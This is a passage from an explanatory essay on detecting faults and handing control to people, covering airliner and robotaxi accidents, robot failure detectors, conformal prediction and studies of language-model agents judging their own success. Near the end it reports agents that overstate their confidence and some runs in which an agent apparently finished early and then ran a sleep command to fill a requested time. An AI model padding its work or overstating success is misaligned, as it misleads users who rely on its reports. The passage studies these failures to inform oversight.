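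Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of the two co-pilots said "we've lost the speeds". Neither began the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which they had not practised at high altitude. The pilot at the controls had already raised the nose sharply, and in less than a minute the aircraft was outside the limits within which it could fly.

A plausibility check then made the situation worse. The stall warning depends on the angle at which the wing meets the air (the angle of attack), which small vanes on the fuselage measure. The computers treat the vane readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, mainly to prevent false warnings on the ground and in normal flight. During the stall the measured speeds fell so low that the warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still stalled and dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the pilot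 correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he seems to have reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again.

The BEA's analysis of the crew describes a problem similar to the one with sensor voting, because failures can happen together. The safety model assumed that pilots would first control the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. A sudden surprise can take away both abilities at once, and the BEA wrote that the model is then in "common failure mode". The icing that removed the speed readings also startled the pilots, so the same event affected both the three probes and their human backup.

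Air France had begun replacing the older model of probe in April 2009 and finished by 11 June. In August, under a directive from the European aviation safety agency EASA, it switched to a different manufacturer's probes in two of the three positions. It later chose to replace the third as well. Mixing makes reduces the share of faults that the probes have in common, but three probes of a make that ices up less often may still be safer. EASA also started work on certification rules that cover ice crystals, and Air France added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The BEA recommended that EASA study a dedicated crew warning for when this kind of monitoring triggers, and review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

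According to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), an AP investigation at the time of the crash found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal, and fined each the maximum of €225,000. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the presiding judge criticised the lower court for overlooking "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". Both companies said they would appeal.

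### The Boeing 737 MAX

Air France 447 had three airspeed sensors that shared a fault. The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the flight-control software involved in its two crashes used only one of them at a time.

That software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It was part of the speed trim system. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, says in its *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) that the speed trim system improves how the aircraft handles at certain speeds and angles of attack. When the angle of attack appeared too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Lion Air flight 610 crashed after take-off from Jakarta in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after take-off from Addis Ababa in March 2019. In both accidents, which killed 346 people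 in total, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS (FAA, 2020).

The Lion Air aircraft had a replacement sensor that an earlier repair had left mis-calibrated. Nobody detected the error at the time, and investigators could not establish whether anyone had properly done the required post-installation test. A self-test would have been little help, because the sensor worked smoothly but gave the wrong angle.

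Comparing the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors would have revealed the fault. Boeing had intended an "AOA DISAGREE" message to be standard on every 737 MAX, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator, so crews of other aircraft got no such warning. MCAS issued no takeover request either. Pilots had to work out what was happening from the movement of the stabiliser and the other effects of the bad reading in the cockpit.

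Pilots could correct the stabiliser with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the false reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its current position, so the movements could add up until the pilots could no longer counter them with the elevator, the control they normally use to raise the nose. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* counts 24 such cycles on the Lion Air flight and argues that MCAS should have reset only when the angle of attack had fallen below the threshold again.

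The first official remedy relied on the crew. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later. For the 737 MAX to return to service, the FAA required that after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

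Boeing changed the software to use both sensors. According to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*, their readings can differ by up to 5.5 degrees. Beyond that limit, MCAS and the rest of the speed trim system switch off, since the aircraft can fly without them. Two sensors are enough for a function that can safely stop. The A330 needed a third airspeed sensor because its automatic flight systems could not do without airspeed data.

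MCAS can now make only one nose-down movement each time the angle of attack rises too high, and its movements are limited so that the pilots can still raise the nose. The disagreement alert works on every aircraft. Boeing also added a monitor that detects and shuts down wrong stabiliser commands from the flight control computers. Pilots therefore no longer have to react quickly to an extremely unlikely computer failure that the FAA and Boeing had found.

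The maintenance changes included a final independent check after each sensor repair. Before each aircraft returned to service, airlines also had to use a fixture to hold each sensor's vane at a known angle and verify the reading. This second check is fully external because the fixture determines the correct reading.

### The Pony.ai crash

On 28 October 2021 a Pony.ai robotaxi test car with no safety operator on board turned right onto Fremont Boulevard in Fremont, California, and began to change lanes to the left, according to a crash report quoted in The Robot Report. During the lane change the driving system shut itself down, and less than 2.5 seconds later the car hit a street sign on the central divider. Nobody was hurt.

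Pony.ai's account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A diagnostic check in the planning software compared location data and found a mismatch, but the difference was only a rounding error. Computers store most decimal numbers approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 can produce 0.30000000000000004, and a program that expects exactly 0.3 will treat this as an error. Programmers usually avoid the problem by accepting any difference smaller than a set tolerance.

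The software had located the car correctly, and Pony.ai called the discrepancy "operationally immaterial". A check that took the size of the discrepancy into account could have ignored it. Instead, a single test that could switch off the whole driving system without confirmation from a second check raised a false alarm.

A takeover request could not have helped, because nobody was in the driver's seat. On the recall form, Pony.ai entered "NR" (not reported) for any warning that can occur. Even if there had been a driver, 2.5 seconds is about half the time that DEKRA's participants needed on average just to get their hands on the wheel, though a professional test driver watching the road would have had a better chance.

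Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected vehicles the next day. In November, California suspended the company's permit for driverless testing, the state's first such suspension, according to Claims Journal (2021). In February 2022 NHTSA told the company that it believed the software had a safety defect. The recall followed in March and was the first of an automated driving system, as Metro US reported. California restored the permit by late 2022 but required a safety driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

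Pony.ai's reported fix covers only the faulty lines of code. It would stop this false alarm but would not protect the car if another check shut the driving system down during a lane change. California's April 2026 rules come closer to addressing the underlying problem by requiring manufacturers to describe how a driverless vehicle will come to a controlled stop when a failure leaves the driving system unable to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. In practice, something separate from the driving system has to keep working and be able to brake.

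### Fault checks around a software agent

A language-model agent's misreadings resemble the failures that ISO 21448 covers. The checks still have equivalents, and invented entries for the shop's database agent from the earlier example can illustrate them.

| Check | How it could work for the database agent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-test | The database reports that the command succeeded | The command was the wrong one |
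| Plausibility check | The total number of rows in all tables must fall by exactly 300 | The agent deleted the wrong 300 customers |
| Comparison | Two different queries must produce the same list of duplicates | Both queries match on e-mail address, and a couple share one |
| Voting | Three runs of the model must agree on what to delete | All three runs misread "duplicate" in the same way |
| Separate monitor | The database refuses any deletion of orders, whatever the agent sends | A harmful change to a customer's address, which the rules allow |

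The self-test uses almost no resources but catches few faults. The plausibility check would have caught the lost orders, because 2,400 rows disappeared instead of 300. The check works because the database counts the rows, so the count doesn't depend on how the model understood the task.

Shared faults matter most in voting when the votes come from runs of one model. If each run were wrong on 10% of tasks and the errors were independent, at least two of three runs would be wrong on 2.8% of tasks. If half of each run's errors came from something all three share, such as an ambiguous instruction, the figure would be about 5.7%. Voting would still remove some errors, but the user would see all three runs agree on many of the tasks where the model had misread the instruction. Runs with different source documents share fewer causes of error, and a check that involves no model probably shares fewer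 still.

The accidents also suggest that a takeover request should identify the cause of a fault. Suppose the agent's database password expires at 02:10. Its software may log a failed backup, an empty sales report and a task that ran out of retries. Each message is accurate but describes only a consequence, as the messages in the A330's cockpit did when they left the crew to find the cause. The owner needs one message reporting that the database has rejected the agent's login since 02:10.

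A monitor that can halt an agent also needs a safe way to stop it. A database can group several changes into one transaction and undo them all if the connection drops before the transaction finishes. Payment services and e-mail servers usually can't do this. If the monitor stops the agent after it has charged a customer's card but before it has recorded the order, the shop has taken the money but doesn't know what to send.

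## Turning a confidence score into a decision to ask

Voting and plausibility checks can reveal a wrong reading, but they help much less when every part works and the situation is new to the system. For example, a robot that learned to fold a flat towel may find the towel crumpled, with a spatula beside it. Nothing in the robot is broken, but it has few examples of such a scene to draw on.

A learned system still produces an answer in a situation like this, and the answer looks like any other. Engineers therefore compute a score that should rise as the answer becomes less reliable, and set a threshold above which the system calls a person. The score needs discrimination, meaning that it ranks failures above successes. For some purposes it also needs calibration, meaning that it matches the real failure rates. For example, about one in ten actions with a predicted 10% chance of failure should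 fail. A score that is always half the true risk ranks actions perfectly but is badly calibrated.

### Where the scores come from

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on different random samples of the same data. Suppose five networks each suggest a steering angle. On a familiar bend they give 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, a variance of 0.004. On a bend with strange markings they give −4, 0, 3, 5 and 6 degrees, a variance of 13.2. The average is 2 degrees both times, so only the disagreement shows that the second answer is a guess.

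Ensembles were long the standard way to detect unfamiliar inputs, according to *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), but training and running several models takes a lot of computation. The members also learn from the same examples, so they can make the same mistake and agree with each other, much as the A330's iced probes did. Sampling several answers from one model avoids the extra training but still takes time. In *SAFE* (2025), a paper on a failure detector for robots, sampling ten actions instead of one made one robot model 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower.

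Another kind of score measures how far a new input lies from the training data. Inside the network, each camera image becomes a list of numbers, called features. Engineers record the average and the spread of these features over the training images, and compare each new image with them. Several robot detectors use the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f contains the features of the new input, μ contains their averages over the training data, and Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The formula measures each deviation from the average relative to the usual spread. If a feature is uncorrelated with the others, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to D² when its standard deviation is 1, but only 0.09 when its standard deviation is 10.

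Distance measures how unfamiliar a state is, not whether the robot will fail in it. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) note in *VLA-FAIL* that a robot may still succeed in an unfamiliar state, and that some failures come from inconsistent plans even when nothing in view is unusual. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) add in *ThriftyDAgger* that familiar situations can be risky. For example, a robot moving a utensil towards someone's mouth needs precision however often it has practised.

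A failure predictor learns from earlier runs, including the times when a person stepped in. SafeDAgger, an early method from self-driving car research, estimated how far the system's action would differ from its human supervisor's. Hoque and colleagues consider this a poor guide to risk, because a large difference is harmless while a gripper crosses empty space, but a small one matters when the gripper is about to grasp something.

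The predictor estimates how likely the robot is to reach its goal. It was trained on the robot's own attempts and on what people did when they took over. The goal has a value of 1, and the value shrinks slightly with every step away from it. If it shrinks by 1% a step, a state fifty steps from certain success has a value of 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61. The risk score is one minus the value, so it is 0.39 even though nothing is wrong. The score can rank states, but it is not a probability of failure.

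People step in when they notice something, so a predictor trained on interventions also learns little about the failures they miss.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose that engineers do have a believable probability p that the next action will fail. Let L be the loss if it fails, h the chance that a person who gets the question catches the failure, and c the cost of asking, including the person's time and the delay. If the system goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the expected cost is c plus the failures that the person misses, c + p(1 − h)L. Asking is cheaper when

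p × L × h > c

This assumes that the person never turns a good action into a bad one.

Suppose the online shop's database agent is considering an action that would do €1,000 of damage if it failed, and each question costs the owner €5 in time and delay. If she catches 90% of failures, the agent should ask whenever p, the chance of failure, exceeds 5 / 900 = 0.0056, about one in 180. If she approves most prompts unread and catches only 14% of failures, the threshold rises to 5 / 140 = 0.036, about one in 28. The table shows the cost of each choice for an action with a 2% chance of failure.

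| Share of failures the owner catches | Ask when p exceeds | Expected cost of going ahead at p = 0.02 | Expected cost of asking at p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0056 | €20 | €7 |
| 14% | 0.036 | €20 | €22.20 |

Under the higher threshold, the owner still stands to lose €20 on average, and asking her doesn't reduce that loss if she won't read the question. The rule compares only acting and asking, and both are bad choices when the person is inattentive. A designer can add a third, such as refusing the action or making it reversible. If a tested backup cuts the loss from €1,000 to €50, the threshold for the attentive owner becomes 5 / 45 = 0.11, and the agent can skip most of its questions.

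All of the rule's inputs can change and are hard to measure. The value of h falls if the agent asks so often that people stop reading its questions. The probability of failure is even harder to measure, because failures are rare near the threshold. At a rate of one in 180, the owner would have to log about 1,800 actions to see ten failures. If the score understates the risk tenfold, an action with a 5% chance of failure is scored at 0.5%, and the agent doesn't ask.

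### A budget for interruptions

Robot researchers have mostly set thresholds without a calibrated probability. In ThriftyDAgger, the user chooses the share of time steps in which the robot may call for help. If that share is 1%, the software sets the threshold at the score that 99% of the robot's past states stay below. It sets separate thresholds for disagreement within an ensemble and for risk, and the robot calls for help if either score exceeds its threshold. The robot takes control back only when its suggestions match the person's actions and the risk is below the median of past states. This stricter condition stops control from passing back and forth.

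Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, the arm succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when it had learned from a person who watched constantly and chose when to step in. When it could call for help, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 18 when it used only the ensemble and 12 when it used only the risk score. The ensemble triggered a call in 1.15% of steps and the risk score in 0.79%, for a total of nearly twice the nominal 1%.

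The researchers also asked ten people to look after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session on average and called for help 7.9 times. With LazyDAgger, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, they completed 5.1 tasks and called 10 times.

A budget protects the person's time but doesn't reflect the stakes. Because the threshold comes from the robot's own past scores, a robot that rarely fails will ask for help about as often as one that fails constantly. The budget also doesn't control how many failures happen without a request for help, which the next method tries to do.

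### KnowNo and the options that remain

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns almost any score into a set of possible answers with a promised rate of including the right one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots whose next step a language model chooses. In one of their examples, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

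1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The software asks the model which option is correct and reads the probability that the model gives to each letter.
3. The researchers have already done the same for 400 example scenarios in which they knew the right answer, and recorded the probability that the model gave to it each time.
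4. From these 400 numbers they work out a cut-off.
5. In a new scene, the software keeps every option whose probability reaches the cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

To include the right answer at least 85% of the time, Ren and colleagues calculate 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, round up to 341, and use the 341st highest of the 400 probabilities as the cut-off. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its right answer is equally likely to land at any of the 401 ranks, so it has a 341 / 401 chance, just over 85%, of landing among the top 341. They also tighten the level slightly so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular 400 examples they collected.

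Suppose the cut-off is 0.07. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.60 and the metal bowl 0.30, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. If the instruction mentions plastic and that option gets 0.97, only the plastic bowl is above it, and the robot goes ahead.

The argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which favoured the answers labelled D and E. KnowNo still produced correct plans 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of cases. With a version of Google's PaLM 2 tuned to follow instructions, it asked in 67%. A poor score therefore means the person has to answer more questions.

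The guarantee is an average over all scenarios and doesn't apply separately to the cases in which the robot acts alone. Suppose a robot with an 85% target asks for help in 60 of 100 tasks and acts alone in 40. The guarantee allows 15 failures in total, and all of them could be among those 40, so more than a third of the robot's unassisted actions could be wrong. The guarantee also doesn't account for stakes, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts as the same error as putting a sweet in the wrong bin.

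The guarantee does not hold at all if the new scenarios differ from the examples, for instance because the robot has moved to a different kitchen. Multi-step plans raise a related problem, because each action changes the scene that follows. To handle this, Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one example and score it by its least confident step. The guarantee also assumes that the text description includes every relevant object, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers correctly, which means h = 1 in the cost rule.

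In tests on real robots, KnowNo came close to its targets but often needed help. An arm sorting toy food, with a target of 75%, had correct plans in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help in 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, had correct plans in 87% of trials but completed only about three quarters of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of the next step, not whether the gripper carries it out successfully.

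### Failure detectors for robots

KnowNo decides before each step whether to ask. More recent methods monitor a robot while it moves and raise an alarm when the attempt seems to be failing. Most of them are for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *SAFE*, these models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but only 30–60% at new ones.

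Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. Its best version estimates how likely the current camera view and arm position would be in a successful run, and the score rises when that likelihood is low. The threshold changes over the course of the task, since a score that is normal during a difficult grasp may indicate a problem during an easy movement. Xu and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction from successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of successful runs should raise an alarm. Unlike KnowNo's guarantee, this one limits false alarms but not missed faults, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

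The tests of FAIL-Detect covered four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures the detector catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag. Random guessing would score about 50%. FAIL-Detect's best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot, but a designer would have to choose one scoring method in advance and might do worse.

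If one run in ten fails, a detector that catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 24% of successes gives about 22 false alarms for every 8 correct ones.

*SAFE* trains its detector on both failed and successful runs. At each step, a network of one or two layers computes a score from the robot model's internal features in less than a millisecond. *SAFE* keeps some tasks out of training to test whether the detector works on new tasks. The table compares how well this score and others separate failed runs from successful ones, averaged over simulated benchmarks. Each figure is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

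| Score | Tasks the detector trained on | Tasks new to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the model's least likely output token | 56 | 62 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 71 | 71 |
| Mahalanobis distance from successful and failed runs | 80 | 67 |
| *SAFE*, simpler version | 81 | 78 |

The first row covers only two of the four benchmarks, because the other two use a model that doesn't produce its movements as tokens. The distance score drops by 13 points on new tasks, while disagreement starts lower but hardly changes. Disagreement may hold steady because it doesn't depend on having seen similar tasks fail.

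### What happens on new tasks and in changed scenes

The simulated results probably overstate the detectors' performance. Three of the four benchmarks use robot models that had already trained on the same collection of tasks, so the held-out tasks were new to the detector but not to the robot. On a real arm with 13 tasks, three of them held out, no method in *SAFE* scored above 64 on the held-out tasks. The detector also stayed close to its guaranteed false-alarm rate on only two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. *SAFE* attributes this to differences between the tasks used to set the threshold and the tasks used to test it.

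FAIL-Detect had similar trouble when the scene changed. In simulation, thresholds from familiar conditions still worked after the researchers moved a camera by 10 centimetres mid-run. On the real robot, they crumpled the towel and added a blue spatula, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. With the old thresholds, most methods did worse in these scenes, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that the successful runs were often slow and jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Thresholds set from successful runs in each new scene worked better, but someone has to collect those runs first.

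*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested *SAFE*'s method on a real arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and new tasks. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that raise an alarm. With one robot model, π0, the detector averaged 0.41 over a range of thresholds. Calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. *SAFECAST* then added runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to both the detector's training data and the examples that set its threshold. This raised the score to 0.54, still below 0.73. With another model, π0-FAST, the same changes raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for calling every run a failure.

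F1 does not count successful runs that a detector correctly leaves alone, so it favours a rule that requests a person on every run. Even so, a detector with a lower F1 than that rule is missing many failures.

Combining scores helps when they fail in different ways. A robot model usually plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. Seligmann and colleagues combine the Mahalanobis distance with a check on whether each new plan contradicts the rest of the previous one, and raise an alarm if either score is too high. They tested six real tasks with two robot models, and neither score alone did well everywhere. The combination's results also depended on the robot model. On a drawer task, its area under the precision–recall curve, a summary of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 with one model and 0.68 with the other.

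Consistent plans can still be wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a robot may stall or drift because its model keeps producing the same output, which a check for contradictions wouldn't detect. The paper's monitor, Sentinel, therefore also gives video of the robot to a vision-language model, which judges whether the task is progressing. This is closer to an external check than the other scores here, because a different model gives the verdict and can see the results of the robot's movements.

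### How early the warning comes

A robot can stop or call for help in time only if the warning comes before the damage. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines the detection time as the first moment when the score exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms, and the paper includes a weight that designers can use to set this trade-off.

Papers measure the delay differently, so their results are hard to compare. *Progress Probes* averages the delay over only the failures that the detector catches. *SAFE* also counts the missed ones, as if the warning had come at the end of the run. A detector that catches only the obvious early failures could look fast on the first measure and slow on the second.

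On average, FAIL-Detect's better scores triggered warnings before a successful run would have finished. STAC, an older method that compares 256 sampled plans at each step, usually did so after that point. It also took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for FAIL-Detect's best score. But many of the warnings in the published examples coincide with a visible mistake, such as the object slipping out of the gripper. A person called then can pick the object up but can't prevent the drop.

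*SAFE* compared its warnings with the moments when people watching the recordings judged that the robot had failed or needed help, and found that some warnings may come earlier. But Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) point out in *FailureSpot* that *SAFE*'s training labels every moment of a failed run as failure, including the opening seconds when the robot is doing fine. The detector therefore does not learn clearly where failure begins, and in their examples it warns too early or too late. *FailureSpot* first trains its detector on signs in the planned movements, such as freezing, sudden jumps or contradictory plans. People then mark the moment of failure only in the runs where the detector is least certain. Ma and colleagues report better detection of both failed runs and the moment of failure.

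The earliest warning comes before the robot moves. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the state a proposed action would lead to, and score that state as well as the current one. A database agent often does not need a learned predictor, because its software can run a command inside a transaction and check the result before making it permanent.

### Setting a threshold for a software agent

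The score that takes the least computing for an agent to get is the probability a language model gives to its own words, but the equivalent score for robots did little better than guessing. An agent can also state its chance of success in words, though this has its own problems. A company that rents its model over the internet usually can't read the internal features that *SAFE* relies on. The remaining options are sampling several answers and learning from the outcomes of past tasks.

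The shop could, for example, take 400 past requests to its database agent, label each with the right action, and set a cut-off as KnowNo does. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label their examples for single-step tasks and about four hours for tasks with several steps. The cut-off would hold only while new requests resembled the old ones and the model stayed the same. After a model update, the shop could reuse most of its labels but would have to rerun the examples, because the probabilities would have changed.

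A single cut-off would treat correcting a typo and deleting a customer record alike, so the owner might want a stricter one for deletions, say 99%. For that she needs at least 99 past deletions with known right answers. With fewer, the calculation can't rule out any option, so the agent asks before every deletion, which may be what she wants anyway.

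## Whether language-model agents can judge their own failures

Instead of labelling past requests, the shop's owner could ask the agent after each task how likely it is that the task succeeded. If the answers were reliable, the agent could apply the cost rule for questions itself and call her only when the risk justified it. Several research groups have measured this reliability, and it depends heavily on what the agent does before it answers.

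### Three questions about a check

"Self-checking" can mean anything from stating a percentage to running a full set of tests. To judge a check, it helps to ask who chooses the test, where the evidence comes from, and who reads the result. The table applies these questions to the shop's agent after it has removed duplicate customers.

| Check | Who chooses the test | Where the evidence comes from | Who reads the result |
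|---|---|---|---|
| The agent states that it is 90% sure it succeeded | The agent | The agent's own account of its work | The agent |
| The agent writes a query to look for remaining duplicates | The agent | The database | The agent |
| The agent's software compares the total row count before and after | The engineer who wrote the software | The database | A program |
| The owner looks up ten customers she knows | The owner | The database | The owner |

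The agent's query uses real data but can still miss the fault if it checks for the wrong thing. For example, an agent that has treated two people with the same e-mail address as one customer will probably search for repeated addresses, find none and report success.

The fixture check on the 737 MAX's sensors does well on all three questions, because the sensor supplies only the reading under test.

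### Asking a model for its chance of success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the first kind of check in the table, a stated percentage, in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They took 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that automatic tests mark as passed or failed. A typical solution changes 107 lines across four files. Three models attempted the tasks, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that each attempt would succeed or had succeeded.

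The estimating agent based its estimates on the task description and existing code before the attempt, on the record of the work so far during it, and on the finished patch (the set of code changes) afterwards. It could read and search files but couldn't run anything, because running the tests would have revealed the answer. The table shows the average estimates in per cent.

| When and how the agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
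|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Halfway through | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| Afterwards, reviewing the patch | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| Afterwards, with instructions to look for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |
| Actual success rate | 35 | 22 | 27 |

Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. Agents told to call a person whenever their estimate fell below 70% would therefore have made no request in most of the failures. Underestimates were much rarer, with estimates below 30% for only 11% of the successful tasks.

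Besides being overconfident, the agents' estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones. When the agents reviewed finished patches, a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure 58% of the time with GPT, 55% with Claude and 51% with Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing. Overconfidence alone would be easy to correct, since anyone who knows that "73%" means 35% in practice can convert the number.

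The estimates made before the work did slightly better, at 62%, 64% and 53%, although the agent had less information. With only 100 tasks, each of these differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting inside Chromium, the software qutebrowser uses to display pages. After reading the patch, the reviewer found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

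The estimates made during the work fell in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but they fell about as much when the attempt succeeded as when it failed. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful attempts. A rule that called the developer at some low estimate, before the agent wasted more time, would therefore have interrupted good and bad attempts at similar rates.

### Asking for bugs

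Reviewers told to search for bugs before estimating whether a patch would work gave the best-calibrated estimates. One task required adding an identifier to a search result in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, and the patch failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, saw that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

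The instruction affected the models differently. It lowered Claude's estimates by 16 points for failed patches and 8 for successful ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. The larger drops for failed patches would be evidence of which patches were bad, but with so few tasks neither difference was statistically significant. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points for failed patches and 11 for successful ones, so the reviewer was more doubtful about both.

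For GPT, Kaddour and colleagues cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 points to 1 by rescaling the ordinary estimates to match the known results. Asking for bugs cut it only to 30. But rescaling can't improve how the estimates rank patches. If a score hardly separates successes from failures, a good rescaling moves every estimate close to 35%, which matches the agent's record but doesn't help the developer decide which patches to read.

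### Confidence during the work and after failures

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), ten models worked on 499 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their own chance of success after every tool call. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models' estimates rose as they worked, and only GPT-4o's fell substantially towards its true success rate.

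Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite trend with Claude Opus 4.5. The studies used different models and tasks, and an agent partway through its own work may also answer differently from a separate agent reading the record. Neither trend is a good signal that a task is failing. The Sonnet models' estimates separated successes from failures better over the early steps, but later did so worse than at the start, because confidence also rose slowly on tasks that would fail. Most of the OpenAI models gradually improved at telling the two apart. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

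Another experiment by Barkan and colleagues shows how overconfidence affects decisions. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that it could complete about half of them, and paid $1 for a success and charged $1 for a failure. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many at first but only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing.

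All the models made roughly rational choices given their own estimates, so their losses came mostly from errors in those estimates. An agent that applies the cost rule correctly will therefore still ask for help too rarely if it overestimates its chance of success. Sonnet 3.5's improvement suggests that showing an agent its past failures is a partial remedy, though somebody has to discover those failures first. The model accepted fewer contracts, but its estimates became no better at ranking tasks.

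### What newer models can tell about their own runs

Companies have since replaced most of these models. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra know how long their own work takes, which is a simpler kind of self-knowledge. The results show how much an agent's account of itself depends on the evidence it can see. They don't measure overconfidence, because an agent can know how long it worked and still be wrong about whether the result is correct.

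For 23 tasks, the researchers asked each agent how long its finished run had taken. With the full record available, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other time cues in the record, the typical error grew to a factor of 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for the other two agents. The good estimates relied on clock readings that other software wrote into the record.

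The study also asked agents to work for a set time. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, while Fable did so in 4%. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify from transcripts, the agent appeared to finish the task early and then ran a command to sleep. An external timer recorded the durations accurately, but the user presumably wanted the agent to spend the time on the task.

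### Agents that test their own work

Agents usually do more than state their chance of success as a percentage. A coding agent can run its program, read the output and fix what is wrong. The evidence then comes from the computer, although the agent chooses the test. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

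The researchers gave each model three attempts at every task. Language models then read the records of these attempts and marked when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the benchmark's official tests to see whether the solution was correct before the agent had checked it. They could then compare the agent's own checks with the test results.

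In one task, an agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It wrote a full proof and ran Coq, which rejected one line. The agent corrected the line and ran Coq again, and the proof passed.

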